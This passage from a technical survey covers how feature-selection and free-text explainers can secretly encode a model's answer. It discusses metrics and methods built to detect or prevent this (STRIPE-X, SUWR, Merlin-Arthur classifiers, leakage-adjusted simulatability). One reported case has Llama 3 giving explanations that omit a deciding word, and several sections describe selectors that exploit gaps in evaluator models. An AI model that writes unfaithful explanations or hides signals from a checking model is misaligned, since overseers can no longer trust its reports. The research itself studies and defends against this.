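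Near-copies are common in practice because neighbouring pixels have similar values and reviewers repeat themselves. The gap of 0.116 between the two predictors doesn't shrink when the choice spreads over copies, so it might make a better penalty. Estimating the gap would require training a predictor on the selector's own explanations. Puli and colleagues don't test such a penalty.

A fixed weight still gives a useful guarantee. For a label with two classes, $I(y;x)$ is at most 0.693, so with $\alpha = 20$, any selector with an ENCODE-METER above 0.035 falls below the threshold.

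### Simulations and REAL-X

Puli and colleagues tested the score on the five-bit version of the example and on a second dataset in which every feature except the control-flow bit is continuous. On each, they scored one selector for each of the three types of encoding. EVAL-X gave the selector that hides the control-flow feature about −0.4, higher than the −0.6 it gave a non-encoding selector that always shows the first feature. With the penalty, all three encoding selectors scored below −0.69, and the non-encoding one stayed above that value.

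The experiments also included REAL-X with a limit of one feature. Its explanations scored below the threshold. On at least 80% of the simulated inputs, they matched the selector that hides the control-flow feature. Some of the remaining mismatches may be due to ties, because showing either $a$ or $b$ gets the same score when the two are equal.

In their own experiments, which had no such tight limit, Jethani and colleagues had found that REAL-X selected the control-flow feature for every input. Poor training can't explain the different result on the five-bit data, because Puli and colleagues didn't train a selector network. They went through every possible input and picked the feature with the highest average log-probability, which gives the best solution to the REAL-X objective under that limit.

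### Cats and dogs

The image test used the four-patch pictures described earlier. The last column below is the estimated ENCODE-METER, which is the gap between the two scores divided by 20.

| Explanation | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X | Implied ENCODE-METER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and relevant animal | no | −0.34 | −0.38 | 0.002 |
| Always the lower right patch | no | −0.61 | −0.61 | 0.000 |
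| Position-based | yes | −0.69 | −5.95 | 0.263 |
| Prediction-based | yes | −0.41 | −1.30 | 0.045 |
| Relevant animal only | yes | −0.41 | −0.87 | 0.023 |

STRIPE-X ranks both non-encoding explanations above all three encoding ones. REAL-X, limited to one patch, chose the relevant animal in every image in the dataset, so its explanations also encode.

That selector falls below the threshold by a narrow margin. Its ENCODE-METER is 0.023, so it would pass if the weight $\alpha$ were below about 12. Puli and colleagues note that $\alpha = 20$ gave known encoding explanations worse scores than known honest ones. This is a reasonable way to set a weight, but it means the correct ranking in this table isn't independent evidence that 20 is large enough elsewhere.

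The estimate is also suspiciously low. If a model could recognise every animal, and the two colours and two animals were equally common, the exact ENCODE-METER for showing only the relevant animal would be 0.216, about nine times the estimate. The patches are only 32 pixels wide, which makes the animals harder to recognise and reduces what any model can measure. But the selection classifier, a 34-layer network trained on 8,000 images, probably missed some of the encoding too.

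### Llama 3 and the reversed adjectives

The selectors above used rules that were known or came from optimising a score. In 2024, Puli and colleagues also tried STRIPE-X on explanations from the language model Llama 3. They generated 10,000 short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", each followed by one of two endings. The ending "that is it" leaves the adjectives as they are, while "oh wait, reverse the adjectives" swaps them. The ending is a control-flow feature because it determines which adjective describes the film.

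The prompt explained this rule with two worked examples, then asked Llama 3 to give the sentiment and select words from the review that explained it. STRIPE-X needs enough examples of each selection, so Puli and colleagues kept only the five most common ones, which covered 8,136 reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a much smaller and older language model, as both the evaluator and the selection classifier.

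The EVAL-X score was −0.497 and ENCODE-METER was 0.114, which gives a STRIPE-X score of −2.78 against a threshold of −0.69. For the review above, Llama 3 selected only "hollow" when the ending was "that is it", and "resplendent" when the ending reversed the adjectives. The selection therefore depended on the ending but didn't include it. On more than 70% of the data, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film and left out the second sentence.

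This is a text version of the three-bit selector. Someone who sees only "hollow" can't tell whether it describes the film or the day, and would have to trust that Llama 3 had worked this out. EVAL-X alone would not have flagged the explanation, since −0.497 is well above the threshold.

Puli and colleagues conclude that the model encodes despite a prompt designed to prevent it. They told Llama 3 to "Include all the words that you looked at", but in the sentence before, they asked for "as few words as possible". These instructions conflict, and leaving out the ending satisfies the request for brevity. So the result is weak evidence that a language model will encode when told plainly to show everything it used. It is better evidence that asking for short explanations can produce encoding without joint training or a fidelity score.

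The experiment also used one model, one template and one prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on how language models explain themselves, warns that removing a comma can change a model's output and that explanations can vary between identical runs. Faithfulness tests rarely measure this sensitivity separately. Rewording the instructions might have produced quite different selections.

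### Newer language models

Nobody appears to have published STRIPE-X scores for a newer language model, but several later papers have tested whether models mention what influenced them. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) is the closest in design. It asks models to name their top three factors from a fixed list, then changes the input to see which factors matter. A factor is sufficient to the extent that the output stays the same when that factor is kept and the other changeable information is removed. The models did not reliably name the three strongest factors, whether strength was measured by necessity or sufficiency.

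That gap resembles the missing ending, but it doesn't measure encoding, because a model can name weak factors without conveying anything through its choice. A sufficiency test on single factors would also undervalue a control-flow feature, since "reverse the adjectives" doesn't determine the answer without the adjectives. A necessity test should find the feature, because changing the ending changes the answer whenever the two adjectives disagree.

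*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts that most affect a model's answers with the concepts its explanations mention. It tested three language models on two question-answering datasets and found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. More encouragingly, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models were consistently more faithful on every metric it considered.

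*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026), which shares two authors with the STRIPE-X paper, reports a less hopeful result from a different test. It extends sufficiency from selected features to free text. The language model writes other inputs that fit its explanation, and the test compares its outputs on those inputs with its original output. The explanations were generally insufficient, and sufficiency was only weakly correlated with model size or accuracy. This doesn't contradict the finding on scale, because an explanation can mention the influential factors and still leave the answer open. It also doesn't show that newer models encode, since an explanation can be insufficient just by being uninformative.

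### Training explainers on the penalised score

A test that detects encoding can also be used as a training objective. Puli and colleagues suggest optimising STRIPE-X directly, or using its scores to guide the fine-tuning of language models, but leave both to future work. Because masks are discrete, ordinary gradients don't pass through them, so Puli and colleagues propose using an estimator that adjusts the probability of each choice according to the score it receives.

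In the three-bit example, changing the objective would help. Suppose the selector incurs a fixed penalty for each bit it shows. Under REAL-X, hiding $c$ becomes the best option once this per-bit penalty passes 0.116. With STRIPE-X at $\alpha = 20$, the non-encoding two-bit explanation beats both the others in the table and showing nothing until the per-bit penalty reaches 0.184, after which showing nothing is better. With a strict limit of one bit, "always $a$" beats the encoding selector. It predicts the label only 70% of the time, but readers can interpret the bit's value directly.

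ENCODE-METER is hard to use in training because it depends on the whole selector. When training changes the mask for one group of inputs, it also changes what that mask reveals on all the others. The selection classifier therefore has to keep retraining, or it will measure an outdated version of the selector. Training then becomes adversarial, because the selector gains from any code that the classifier fails to detect. The attacks by Hsia and colleagues exploited the mistakes of a fixed evaluator, and STRIPE-X adds a second learned model that also makes mistakes.

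Better models wouldn't remove the problem, because spreading a code over near-copies lowers even the exact penalty. In the example with eight copies of each bit, a selector limited to one feature scores higher by encoding on every input than by always showing the same copy of $a$. Encoding would score lower if the penalty had a larger weight, but with more copies it would score higher again.

One way to avoid such codes is to train explainers on something other than predictability. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tunes language models to report, among other things, which parts of an input affect another model's output, as measured by removing those parts. Because the measurement is made before the explanation is written, the explainer has no second model to pass a code to. For the reversed reviews, removing the ending would often change the answer,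 so an accurate report would have to include the ending. However, the measurement requires running the model on inputs with pieces missing, the problem that ROAR's retraining was meant to solve.

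## Selection procedures built to prevent encoding

The evaluators and penalties described so far let the selector use the whole input and are meant to remove the benefit of encoding the answer. Oosterhuis and colleagues instead restrict what the selector can use, since it can encode only information it has received. Their method, SUWR ("sequential unmasking without reversion"), chooses each new feature using only the values it has already revealed.

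### Revealing one feature at a time

For each input, SUWR works as follows:

1. Hide every feature.
2. Compute a probability of stopping from the visible values, and draw at random whether to stop.
3. If the draw says to continue, compute a probability for each hidden feature, again from the visible values alone, and draw the next feature to show.
4. Keep everything shown so far and go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.
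5. Predict the label from the values visible at the end.

To see why this can't encode, take a run on the three-bit example that shows $c$, then $a$, and then stops. Let $s$ be the probability of stopping and $\pi$ the probability of the next choice, each given the visible values. The probability of this run is

$$(1-s(\varnothing))\,\pi(c \mid \varnothing)\cdot(1-s(c))\,\pi(a \mid c)\cdot s(c,a).$$

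No factor depends on $b$ or on the label. The same is true of the other route to this mask, which shows $a$ first, so the total probability of ending with $a$ and $c$ depends only on their values. That is the condition for having neither label leakage nor feature leakage. The proof depends on the rule against withdrawing features, because a selector that could look at $c$, use it to choose $a$ and then hide $c$ again would be the encoding selector described earlier.

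The best SUWR procedure for the three bits shows $c$ first, then $a$ if $c = 1$ or $b$ if $c = 0$. Its predictions are right 90% of the time, the same as with the full input. Starting with $a$ would take more bits. If the procedure shows $b$ next and it agrees with $a$, it can stop there, because the label matches their common value 90% of the time whatever $c$ is. But half the time they disagree and the procedure has to show $c$ too, so it shows 2.5 bits on average instead of 2.

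With a penalty for each bit shown, SUWR switches from the two-bit explanation to showing nothing at the same point as STRIPE-X with a weight of 20, but SUWR needs no second model to estimate the encoding. With a strict limit of one bit, SUWR can do no better than always showing $a$ (or always $b$).

SUWR's selector and predictor can safely be trained together because the selector cannot encode the answer in its selections for the predictor to learn. In each training round, Oosterhuis and colleagues draw a full sequence of selections without stopping, then weight the prediction error at each step by the probability that SUWR would have stopped there.

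### The blind first choice

No features are visible at the start, so the probabilities for the first feature are the same for every input. Training can favour a feature that is useful on average, but it can't adapt the first choice to individual inputs.

As we saw earlier, a leak-free method that shows only one feature must choose it blindly if every combination of feature values can occur. When some combinations can't occur, it may not have to. In an example from Oosterhuis and colleagues, exactly one of three bits is 1. A selector can show that bit alone without leaking anything, because a reader who sees the 1 already knows that the others are 0. SUWR has to search for the 1 and keep every 0 it finds on the way, so its explanations average 5/3 bits if the three cases are equally likely.

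Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that SUWR can reproduce any leak-free selector when every combination can occur, but they could not prove one step. One of them, Lyu, announces a proof at the start of the SUWR chapter in a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval*, but still calls the claim a conjecture in the chapter's introduction.

A small counterexample, found in neither work, disproves the conjecture. Three independent fair bits are arranged in a circle, and the label indicates whether all three are equal. If they aren't, a 0 is followed by a 1 at exactly one place on the circle, and the selector shows those two bits. If they are all equal, it shows all three.

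| Bits | What the selector shows |
|---|---|
| 010 or 011 | first = 0, second = 1 |
| 001 or 101 | second = 0, third = 1 |
| 100 or 110 | third = 0, first = 1 |
| 000 or 111 | all three |

In each of the first three rows, the selection is the same whether the hidden bit is 0 or 1, so nothing leaks. SUWR can't reproduce this selector, because whichever bit it shows first is hidden in one of those rows. The selector in the table shows 2.25 bits on average, and they always determine the label. SUWR needs an average of 2.5 bits to do the same. A blind first choice is therefore unavoidable for one-feature explanations, but for longer ones it is a limitation of SUWR.

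Oosterhuis and colleagues also describe SUWR as, to their knowledge, the first and only method that selects features separately for each input without leakage. There is reason to doubt this, because their discussion of related work includes earlier methods that choose each measurement using only the results so far. Researchers built these methods for settings where measurements are expensive, such as medical testing, and did not analyse leakage. The proof for SUWR would also cover any of them that reports every measurement it took.

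### The leak-free frontier

A selector must be leaking if its error is below the lowest that any leak-free selector can reach with the same number of features. Oosterhuis and colleagues compute this limit for a small problem with ten independent fair bits, grouped into five pairs. The label is the square of the number of pairs in which both bits are 1.

They find the limit by linear programming, a way of minimising a linear objective under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of showing each possible set of visible values. Each of the ten bits can be 0, 1 or hidden, so there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ unknowns. Two inputs that agree on the visible values share the same unknown, so the program can't represent a selector that leaks. For each of the 1,024 inputs, the probabilities of its possible masks must add up to 1. The objective is the squared prediction error plus a penalty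 for each visible feature, and varying the penalty traces out the frontier, the best possible trade-off between error and length. The method needs complete knowledge of the data, so it works only for toy problems.

L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet (a single network that both selects and predicts) all did better than the frontier allows. TabNet predicted every label correctly from two features, although no two bits determine the label. SUWR came close to the frontier without crossing it.

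REAL-X's selector can still beat the frontier, even though the predictor trains on random masks and never adapts to the selector. Oosterhuis and colleagues describe REAL-X as adding noise to the masks and conclude that this isn't enough to prevent encoding. With nothing visible, the best prediction is the average label, 2.5. If the explanation shows a 0 from each of two different pairs, the best prediction falls to 1.125. Over all inputs with those two zeros, the mean squared error is 2.67. But a selector that reads the whole input can use this explanation only for inputs whose label is 1, where the squared error is 0.016. The selector can thus choose which values to show so that the best prediction from the visible values is close to the label.

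Crossing the frontier proves leakage only in the broad sense that includes feature leakage. For instance, a selector could check both bits of each pair and show one 0 if the pair contains any, or both bits if it doesn't. The visible values determine the label, so this selector doesn't encode, yet it shows only 6.25 bits on average, while a leak-free selector needs 7.5 for perfect prediction. TabNet's two features do prove encoding, because values that leave the label undetermined can't make a prediction certain unless the selector encodes. For the other three methods, crossing the frontier doesn't by itself show how much of their advantage came from encoding the label.

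### Accuracy on new data

In that test, the methods were trained and scored on the same 1,024 inputs. Oosterhuis and colleagues then used the eleven-feature synthetic benchmark, with 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 for testing. The table gives results for the first of the three datasets in which the eleventh feature controls which others matter.

| Method | Shows the control-flow feature | Relevant features found | Irrelevant share of selection | AUROC |
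|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 56.5% | 79.2% | 34.7% | 0.781 |
| INVASE | 56% | 91% | 10.2% | 0.792 |
| TabNet | 99.7% | 91.5% | 29.5% | 0.789 |
| REAL-X | 100% | 99.9% | 41.9% | 0.748 |
| SUWR | 100% | 98.0% | 20.0% | 0.810 |

A predictor given exactly the relevant features reached 0.818, while one given all eleven features reached only 0.558. SUWR also had the highest AUROC of the five on the other two control-flow datasets, and it consistently learned to show the control-flow feature first.

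Oddly, the leaking methods did worse here, even though they beat the theoretical limit in the previous test. Oosterhuis and colleagues believe that a selector that can leak has more ways to overfit, so its codes work on the training examples but fail on new ones. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The baseline figures also depend heavily on who runs the experiment. On similar data, Jethani and colleagues had found at most 10.7% irrelevant features in REAL-X's selections.

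The last experiments used images. SUWR selected single pixels from MNIST digits and patches of 3 by 3 pixels from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags). It was more accurate than REAL-X and than a fixed selection, which shows the same pixels of every image. On MNIST, SUWR's advantage over the fixed selection almost disappeared beyond thirty pixels. On Fashion-MNIST, SUWR with six patches was more accurate than the fixed selection with ten. REAL-X did worse than the fixed selection on both datasets.

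SUWR identified a pair of trousers from two patches, and a bag from three patches on its edges and an empty one at the top. SUWR chose the position of the empty patch before it knew that the patch was empty, so the emptiness is real evidence, unlike the black pixels that L2X used as a code. The choice of position reveals nothing beyond the patches already visible. This guarantee covers only what the predictor received, so people may still find two patches an unconvincing basis for recognising trousers.

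Each round also needs another run of the selection model, so revealing one pixel at a time becomes slow for large images. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest lighter models that reveal several features at once. This preserves the guarantee, since the model chooses each group using only what was already visible.

### A second predictor for the hidden words

An older approach lets the selector read the whole text but penalises it for leaving out useful evidence. Yu and colleagues proposed it in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, which also described the period-and-comma code. They add a third model, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words the selector did not show. The selector is rewarded when the ordinary predictor succeeds and the complement predictor fails.

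Let $H(y \mid \text{shown})$ be the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the selected words, and $H(y \mid \text{hidden})$ the uncertainty that remains after seeing the others. The selector pays an extra penalty of

$$\max\{0,\; H(y \mid \text{shown}) - H(y \mid \text{hidden}) + h\},$$

which disappears once the hidden words leave at least $h$ more uncertainty than the shown ones. Further terms keep the selection short and limit how many separate pieces it has.

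This works well against a one-feature code. If the selector shows a single corner pixel to signal a 3, the complement predictor gets the other 783 pixels and can easily recognise the digit. It can also detect which pixel is missing. To avoid the penalty, the selector has to show the parts of the image that reveal the digit.

The method also improved the selections in beer reviews. For the selector that knew the predicted label, adding the complement predictor reduced accuracy using only the unselected words from 85.8% to 73.6%, while accuracy using only the selected words fell only slightly, from 87.0% to 85.3%. On the related set of reviews with human markings, the share of selected words that people had also marked rose from 68% to 86%. But 73.6% is far above the 51.3% that the complement predictor achieved when no words were left, so the selections still left out a lot of evidence.

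Yu and colleagues also showed people only the unselected words and asked them to guess the sentiment. With the new method, people guessed correctly 58.0% of the time and said they had too little information in 54.0% of cases. With Lei and colleagues' original method, the figures were 63.5% and 43.5%.

According to the paper's theorem, a selection is an optimum of the objective if it is short, predicts the label as well as the full text and leaves the required gap, assuming the predictors are powerful enough to learn the exact probabilities. Such a selection can still encode, as the three-bit example shows. The problem, as with ROAR, is that the bits the encoding selector hides carry no information about the label. The remaining uncertainty about the label is 0.325 given the shown part and 0.693 given the hidden part, and no selector can produce a larger gap. The non-encoding explanation,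 which also shows $c$, has the same gap but uses one more bit, so the preference for short selections favours the encoding one.

### A hostile selector

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar counterexample with four film reviews. The selector uses the word "The" to signal that "good" or "bad" has its opposite meaning. The selections identify the class perfectly, the leftover text predicts it no better than chance, and each selected phrase on its own is equally common in both classes.

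Their own design also has three models, with names borrowed from a type of mathematical proof in which a verifier questions a more powerful prover. Arthur is the predictor and may answer "don't know". Merlin is a selector that shows Arthur features to help it name the right class. Morgana is a second selector that reads the same input and looks for features that will make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur's input doesn't indicate which selector chose the features.

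Suppose Merlin signals "boat" with a patch of sea and "island" with a patch of sky, although both kinds of picture contain sea and sky. Morgana can then show Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat, and he will answer "island". Arthur can avoid such errors only by answering "don't know" to both patches, which makes the code useless to Merlin. The corner-pixel code for digits fails in the same way, because Morgana can show the pixel that means 3 in an image of an 8.

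The design also rejects the encoding selector in the three-bit example. In the version where the label always equals the relevant bit, if Arthur trusts any single $a$ or $b$, Morgana can show him the irrelevant one and fool him whenever the two bits differ, which is half the time. If Merlin shows $c$ as well, Arthur can see whether the other bit is relevant and answer "don't know" when it isn't. The hostile selector can therefore expose a missing control-flow feature, which a complement predictor can't do.

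### The Merlin-Arthur guarantee

The guarantee concerns average precision. Among all inputs that match a given input on the features Merlin shows, precision is the share that belong to the same class as that input. Like EVAL-X, precision measures what the feature values support regardless of how the selector chose them, but Wäldchen and colleagues bound it without having to model the data.

They measure two error rates on test data. The completeness error $\epsilon_c$ is how often Arthur fails to name the right class with Merlin's features, and the soundness error $\epsilon_s$ is how often Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong one, each taken for the worse of the two classes. When the classes are equally common, the theorem says

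$$\text{average precision} \;\ge\; 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{k\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+k\,\epsilon_s}, \qquad k = \frac{\kappa}{r}.$$

Here $r$ is Morgana's success in finding misleading features relative to Merlin's success in finding helpful ones, on inputs where such features exist. The quantity $\kappa$ is the dataset's "asymmetric feature correlation", which is large when some set of features is spread over many inputs in one class but concentrated in a few inputs of the other.

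Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate $\kappa$ with a dataset of fish and fruit pictures in which $\kappa$ is 6. The first class has six pictures with a single fish each, plus one picture with all six fruits. The second has six pictures with a single fruit each, plus one with all six fish. Every fish appears once in each class, so seeing a particular fish doesn't help identify the class. Yet Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and this code fails on only 2 of the 14 pictures. Morgana can't exploit it on the other 12 because each contains only one object.

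The bound weakens quickly as $k$ grows. With both error rates at 5%, it guarantees a precision of 0.90 if $k = 1$, but only 0.61 if $k = 10$ and 0.11 if $k = 100$. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm whether a given dataset has a small $\kappa$. If an explanation may use any subset of the pixels, $\kappa$ can grow exponentially with the size of the image. They assume that both $\kappa$ and $r$ stay moderate, and conjecture that Merlin would have difficulty finding the features that make $\kappa$ large. The theory also covers only two-class problems in which the input fully determines the label.

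They tested a one-feature code on census records. They trained the system to accept only men, allowed it to show one feature per person, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana's influence on training, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned the code. When the training required high soundness, Merlin showed the person's sex despite the penalty. With a larger penalty, Merlin hid it again, but accuracy dropped to 0.45, close to chance.

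Wäldchen and colleagues removed marital status and relationship from the records because both correlate strongly with sex. When they left these features in instead, Merlin could use them to convey a person's sex. The values are real evidence of sex, so this isn't encoding, but an auditor looking only for the word "sex" would miss the discrimination.

On pairs of MNIST digits, the measured precision always exceeded the calculated bound, which supports the assumption about $\kappa$ for that dataset. For small explanations, though, the bound was far below the measured value, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two digits.

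### Filling in the hidden values

Hide&Seek, the 2026 method that replaces hidden values with random draws, tries to stop the predictor from reading the code. Ellinson and colleagues state that leakage is theoretically impossible in an idealised version, where each feature is either fully shown or fully hidden and the replacements follow their true distribution given the shown values. If the predictor receives this completed input without the mask, it can't tell a real corner pixel from a realistic replacement, so a position-based code fails.

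But the selector can still encode under the formal definition. Suppose it may show only one of the three bits. If it shows the relevant bit and random draws replace the other two, the predictor's average log-probability is −0.509. A selector that shows one bit without encoding scores at most −0.611. The objective therefore still favours hiding $c$, even though the predictor's input doesn't indicate which bit is real.

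Unlike the ideal version, the practical version allows partly hidden features during training and draws each replacement from that feature's overall distribution, regardless of the shown values. When features are correlated, these replacements may be inconsistent with the real values, and a predictor could use the mismatch to identify which features are real. Ellinson and colleagues report that the method remained robust in their experiments, but the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this version.

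### Explaining a model already in use

SUWR, the complement method, Merlin-Arthur classifiers and Hide&Seek all train a new predictor, and they most directly explain that predictor's output. If a hospital adopts SUWR for diagnosis, it knows exactly which values the prediction used. But it can't get the same assurance by attaching SUWR to a diagnostic model it already has, because the existing model reads the whole record.

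SUWR could learn to predict the existing model's outputs instead of the true diagnoses. Its explanations would then show values that predict those outputs, without encoding the outputs in the choice of which values to show. But these might not be the values the existing model relies on. If a bank's software refuses loans based on postcode, and income is correlated with postcode, SUWR might show income and predict most refusals correctly.

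Wäldchen and colleagues propose that regulators could require companies to use Merlin-Arthur classifiers, for example in hiring. An auditor would use their own Morgana to test whether Arthur can be misled. This is feasible for the census data, because the auditor can try all 3,432 ways to choose seven of the fourteen features. With larger inputs, the auditor's search has to be about as powerful as the company's, or the system may look sounder than it is.

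Lyu says that SUWR also applies to search engines, but the thesis tests it only on the synthetic data and images used in the 2024 paper. In an earlier chapter, TabNet ranked documents using fewer than ten features each and outperformed a neural network that had all of them. TabNet encoded labels in the ten-bit test, so its rankings may not depend on those few features alone.

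## Answer-revealing wording and leakage-adjusted simulatability

SUWR prevents encoding by controlling what the selector can read before it chooses each feature. Free-text explanations lack this control because the model that writes them has usually read the whole input and may already have chosen its answer. The easiest way for the model to score well with a simulator is to state that answer. If a classifier picks option B, the explanation "It must be B, since B fits best" lets the simulator predict the classifier's output without explaining why the classifier picked it.

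Subtracting the simulator's accuracy on the input alone doesn't remove this incentive. Suppose the simulator is right 60% of the time without explanations and copies the stated answer whenever it gets one. Its accuracy then rises by 40 percentage points, the most any explanation could add. Hase and colleagues designed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to distinguish between this copying and help from an explanation's content.

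### Wording that reveals the label

They tested LAS on two datasets with human-written explanations. CommonsenseQA has everyday questions with three possible answers. SNLI has pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

An SNLI explanation can give the label away without naming it. In one example, the premise describes a clergyman putting a black substance on a man's forehead, and the hypothesis is that the men are at church. The human explanation reads "You can not infer they are at church." Anyone who knows the task can tell from "can not infer" that the label is neutral, even without seeing the premise. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, point out that "A is a B" sentences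 tend to go with entailment and "A is not a B" sentences with contradiction. In preliminary experiments, they also found that switching the label given to an explanation generator could change the form of the sentence it wrote. An explainer can therefore convey the label through grammar and fill the rest of the sentence with almost anything.

An explanation can also reveal the answer while giving a reason for it. One CommonsenseQA question asks what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and the choices are passing out, death and exhaustion. A model explained its answer with "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". This identifies the third choice as clearly as naming it would, but it also connects the question to the answer.

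### Computing LAS

Label leakage, in this setting, means that the simulator can recover the model's answer from the explanation alone. LAS uses it to sort the items into two groups:

1. For each item, ask the simulator to predict the model's output from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone.
2. Mark the item as leaking if the prediction from the explanation alone is right, and as non-leaking if it is wrong.
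3. Within each group, subtract the simulator's accuracy on the input alone from its accuracy with the input and explanation together.
4. Average the two differences, giving both groups the same weight.

Let $k_i$ be 1 if item $i$ leaks and 0 if it doesn't, and let $n_0$ and $n_1$ be the sizes of the groups. Then

$$\text{LAS}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,k_i = g}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, \hat e_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac12\left(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\right).$$

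Suppose an explainer writes explanations for 100 items, and 90 of them leak.

| Group | Items | Right with explanation | Right from input alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 90 | 54 | 0.40 |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 5 | 6 | −0.10 |
| All | 100 | 95 | 60 | 0.35 |

The raw gain is 0.35, but LAS is $(0.40 - 0.10)/2 = 0.15$. The explanations helped a lot when they revealed the answer and hurt slightly when they didn't. The raw gain mostly reflects the leaking items because they make up nine in ten.

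Hase and colleagues justify the grouping with a causal diagram in which the simulator's success depends on the input, the explanation's content, and whether the explanation leaks the answer. They aim to hold leakage constant by comparing items with the same leakage status, so that any remaining gain comes from content. Weighting the groups equally keeps the larger one from dominating.

### Results for four explainers

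Hase and colleagues used T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter language model, as the simulator, and trained a separate copy on each explainer's outputs and explanations. During training they sometimes removed the whole input or the whole explanation, so that one model could predict from the input, the explanation, or both. Without this step, the simulator relied too heavily on explanations and did worse on the input alone than a model trained only on inputs. This weak baseline would have made every explanation look more helpful than it was.

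The four explainers were also T5 models. The two "reasoning" explainers (RE) generated explanations from the input alone, while the two "rationalizing" ones (RA) also received an answer to support. In the multi-task versions (MT), one model learned both to predict and to explain. In the serial versions (ST), a classifier took the explanations as input before choosing an answer, so the serial rationalizing model (ST-RA) generated an explanation for every possible answer and the classifier compared them.

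The table gives simulator accuracy and LAS, with LAS in percentage points and 95% intervals. For human explanations, the simulator had to predict the label in the dataset.

| Explanations | SNLI accuracy | SNLI LAS | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.36% | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 90.11% | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
| MT-RE | 93.72% | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 81.05% | −7.07 ± 3.59 |
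| MT-RA | 99.97% | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 92.31% | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
| ST-RE | 93.87% | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 82.21% | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
| ST-RA | 99.84% | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 88.53% | 10.32 ± 3.39 |

MT-RA, which writes an explanation for an answer it has already chosen, had the highest simulator accuracy on both datasets. On SNLI, the simulator mispredicted only about 3 of 9,824 outputs. MT-RA's leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) was close to that of the human explanations, but the interval reaches almost to zero. On CommonsenseQA, MT-RA beat the human explanations on accuracy, but its LAS was indistinguishable from zero. LAS therefore corrects a ranking that accuracy alone would get badly wrong.

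ST-RA's explanations scored about as well as human ones on both datasets, though Hase and colleagues caution that this doesn't make them as good in every respect. They attribute MT-RE's low scores to non-leaking explanations that misled the simulator. ST-RE's weakness was that its explanations tended to leak on items where the simulator could already guess the output from the input.

LAS also showed the weakness of scoring explanations by their similarity to human ones. On SNLI, the four explainers scored between 19.4 and 20.9 on BLEU, a measure of shared phrases, but their LAS ranged from −15.83 to 6.74.

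### Good explanations also leak

By the simulator's estimate, human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and about 97% on SNLI. Hase and colleagues conclude that an explanation's quality depends on its content, not on whether it leaks. This seems right, because good reasons for a conclusion usually let a reader work it out. For example, "The reviewer enjoyed the film and admired the cast" reveals that the classifier called the review positive, and an explanation that didn't reveal this would be a poor one.

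Label leakage is therefore a much broader category than encoding. A mask encodes the answer when the selector's choice of what to show adds information beyond what the shown values support. A sentence has no such division between choice and values, because its wording carries the reasons and the conclusion together. The explanation-only test can detect the answer in an explanation, but not whether the explanation contains anything else.

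LAS keeps the leaking items for this reason, but in that group the simulator with the explanation has access to the leaked answer, while the simulator with only the input does not. The difference in their accuracy therefore includes the whole benefit of the leak. Holding the leak constant would require a baseline that also reveals the answer, but then both simulators would be near perfect and their accuracy would barely differ. Later text metrics therefore use other methods to try to measure what a text adds beyond the answer.

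An explainer that only restates the answer can still get a positive LAS. Suppose it states the answer on 95 items, 57 of which the simulator would have got right without the explanation. The simulator now gets all 95 right, a gain of 0.40. On 5 more items the explainer writes something meaningless. The simulator can't guess the answer from these explanations alone, so the items count as non-leaking, and its predictions don't change, so the gain is 0. LAS is the average of the two gains, 0.20. That is higher than the 0.15 in the worked example, although this explainer never gives a reason. If it restated the answer on every item, the non-leaking group would be empty and LAS would be undefined.

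### Experts and paid raters

To check the automatic simulator, three members of the team performed the same task on 600 items. As in the simulator's tests, one person saw only the input for each item, another saw only the explanation, and a third saw both. The explanations came from humans and from ST-RA, on both datasets, and the team chose the items so that leaking and non-leaking explanations were both well represented.

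| | Experts missed the answer | Experts recovered the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator marked non-leaking | 127 | 87 |
| Simulator marked leaking | 45 | 341 |

The rank correlation between the two judgments was 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This supports the leakage marker reasonably well overall, but its errors are mostly leaks that it missed. The experts could recover the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations (41%) that the simulator had marked as non-leaking. The non-leaking group is therefore a less reliable measure of how much an explanation helps when it doesn't give the answer away.

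The simulator and the experts agreed less on whether an explanation helped. Each item contributes 1 to LAS if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse and 0 if it made no difference. The rank correlation between the simulator's values and the experts' was only 0.29. The explanation corrected the simulator on 159 items. On 50 of these it also corrected the experts, and on 104 it made no difference to them, often because they could already predict the answer from the input.

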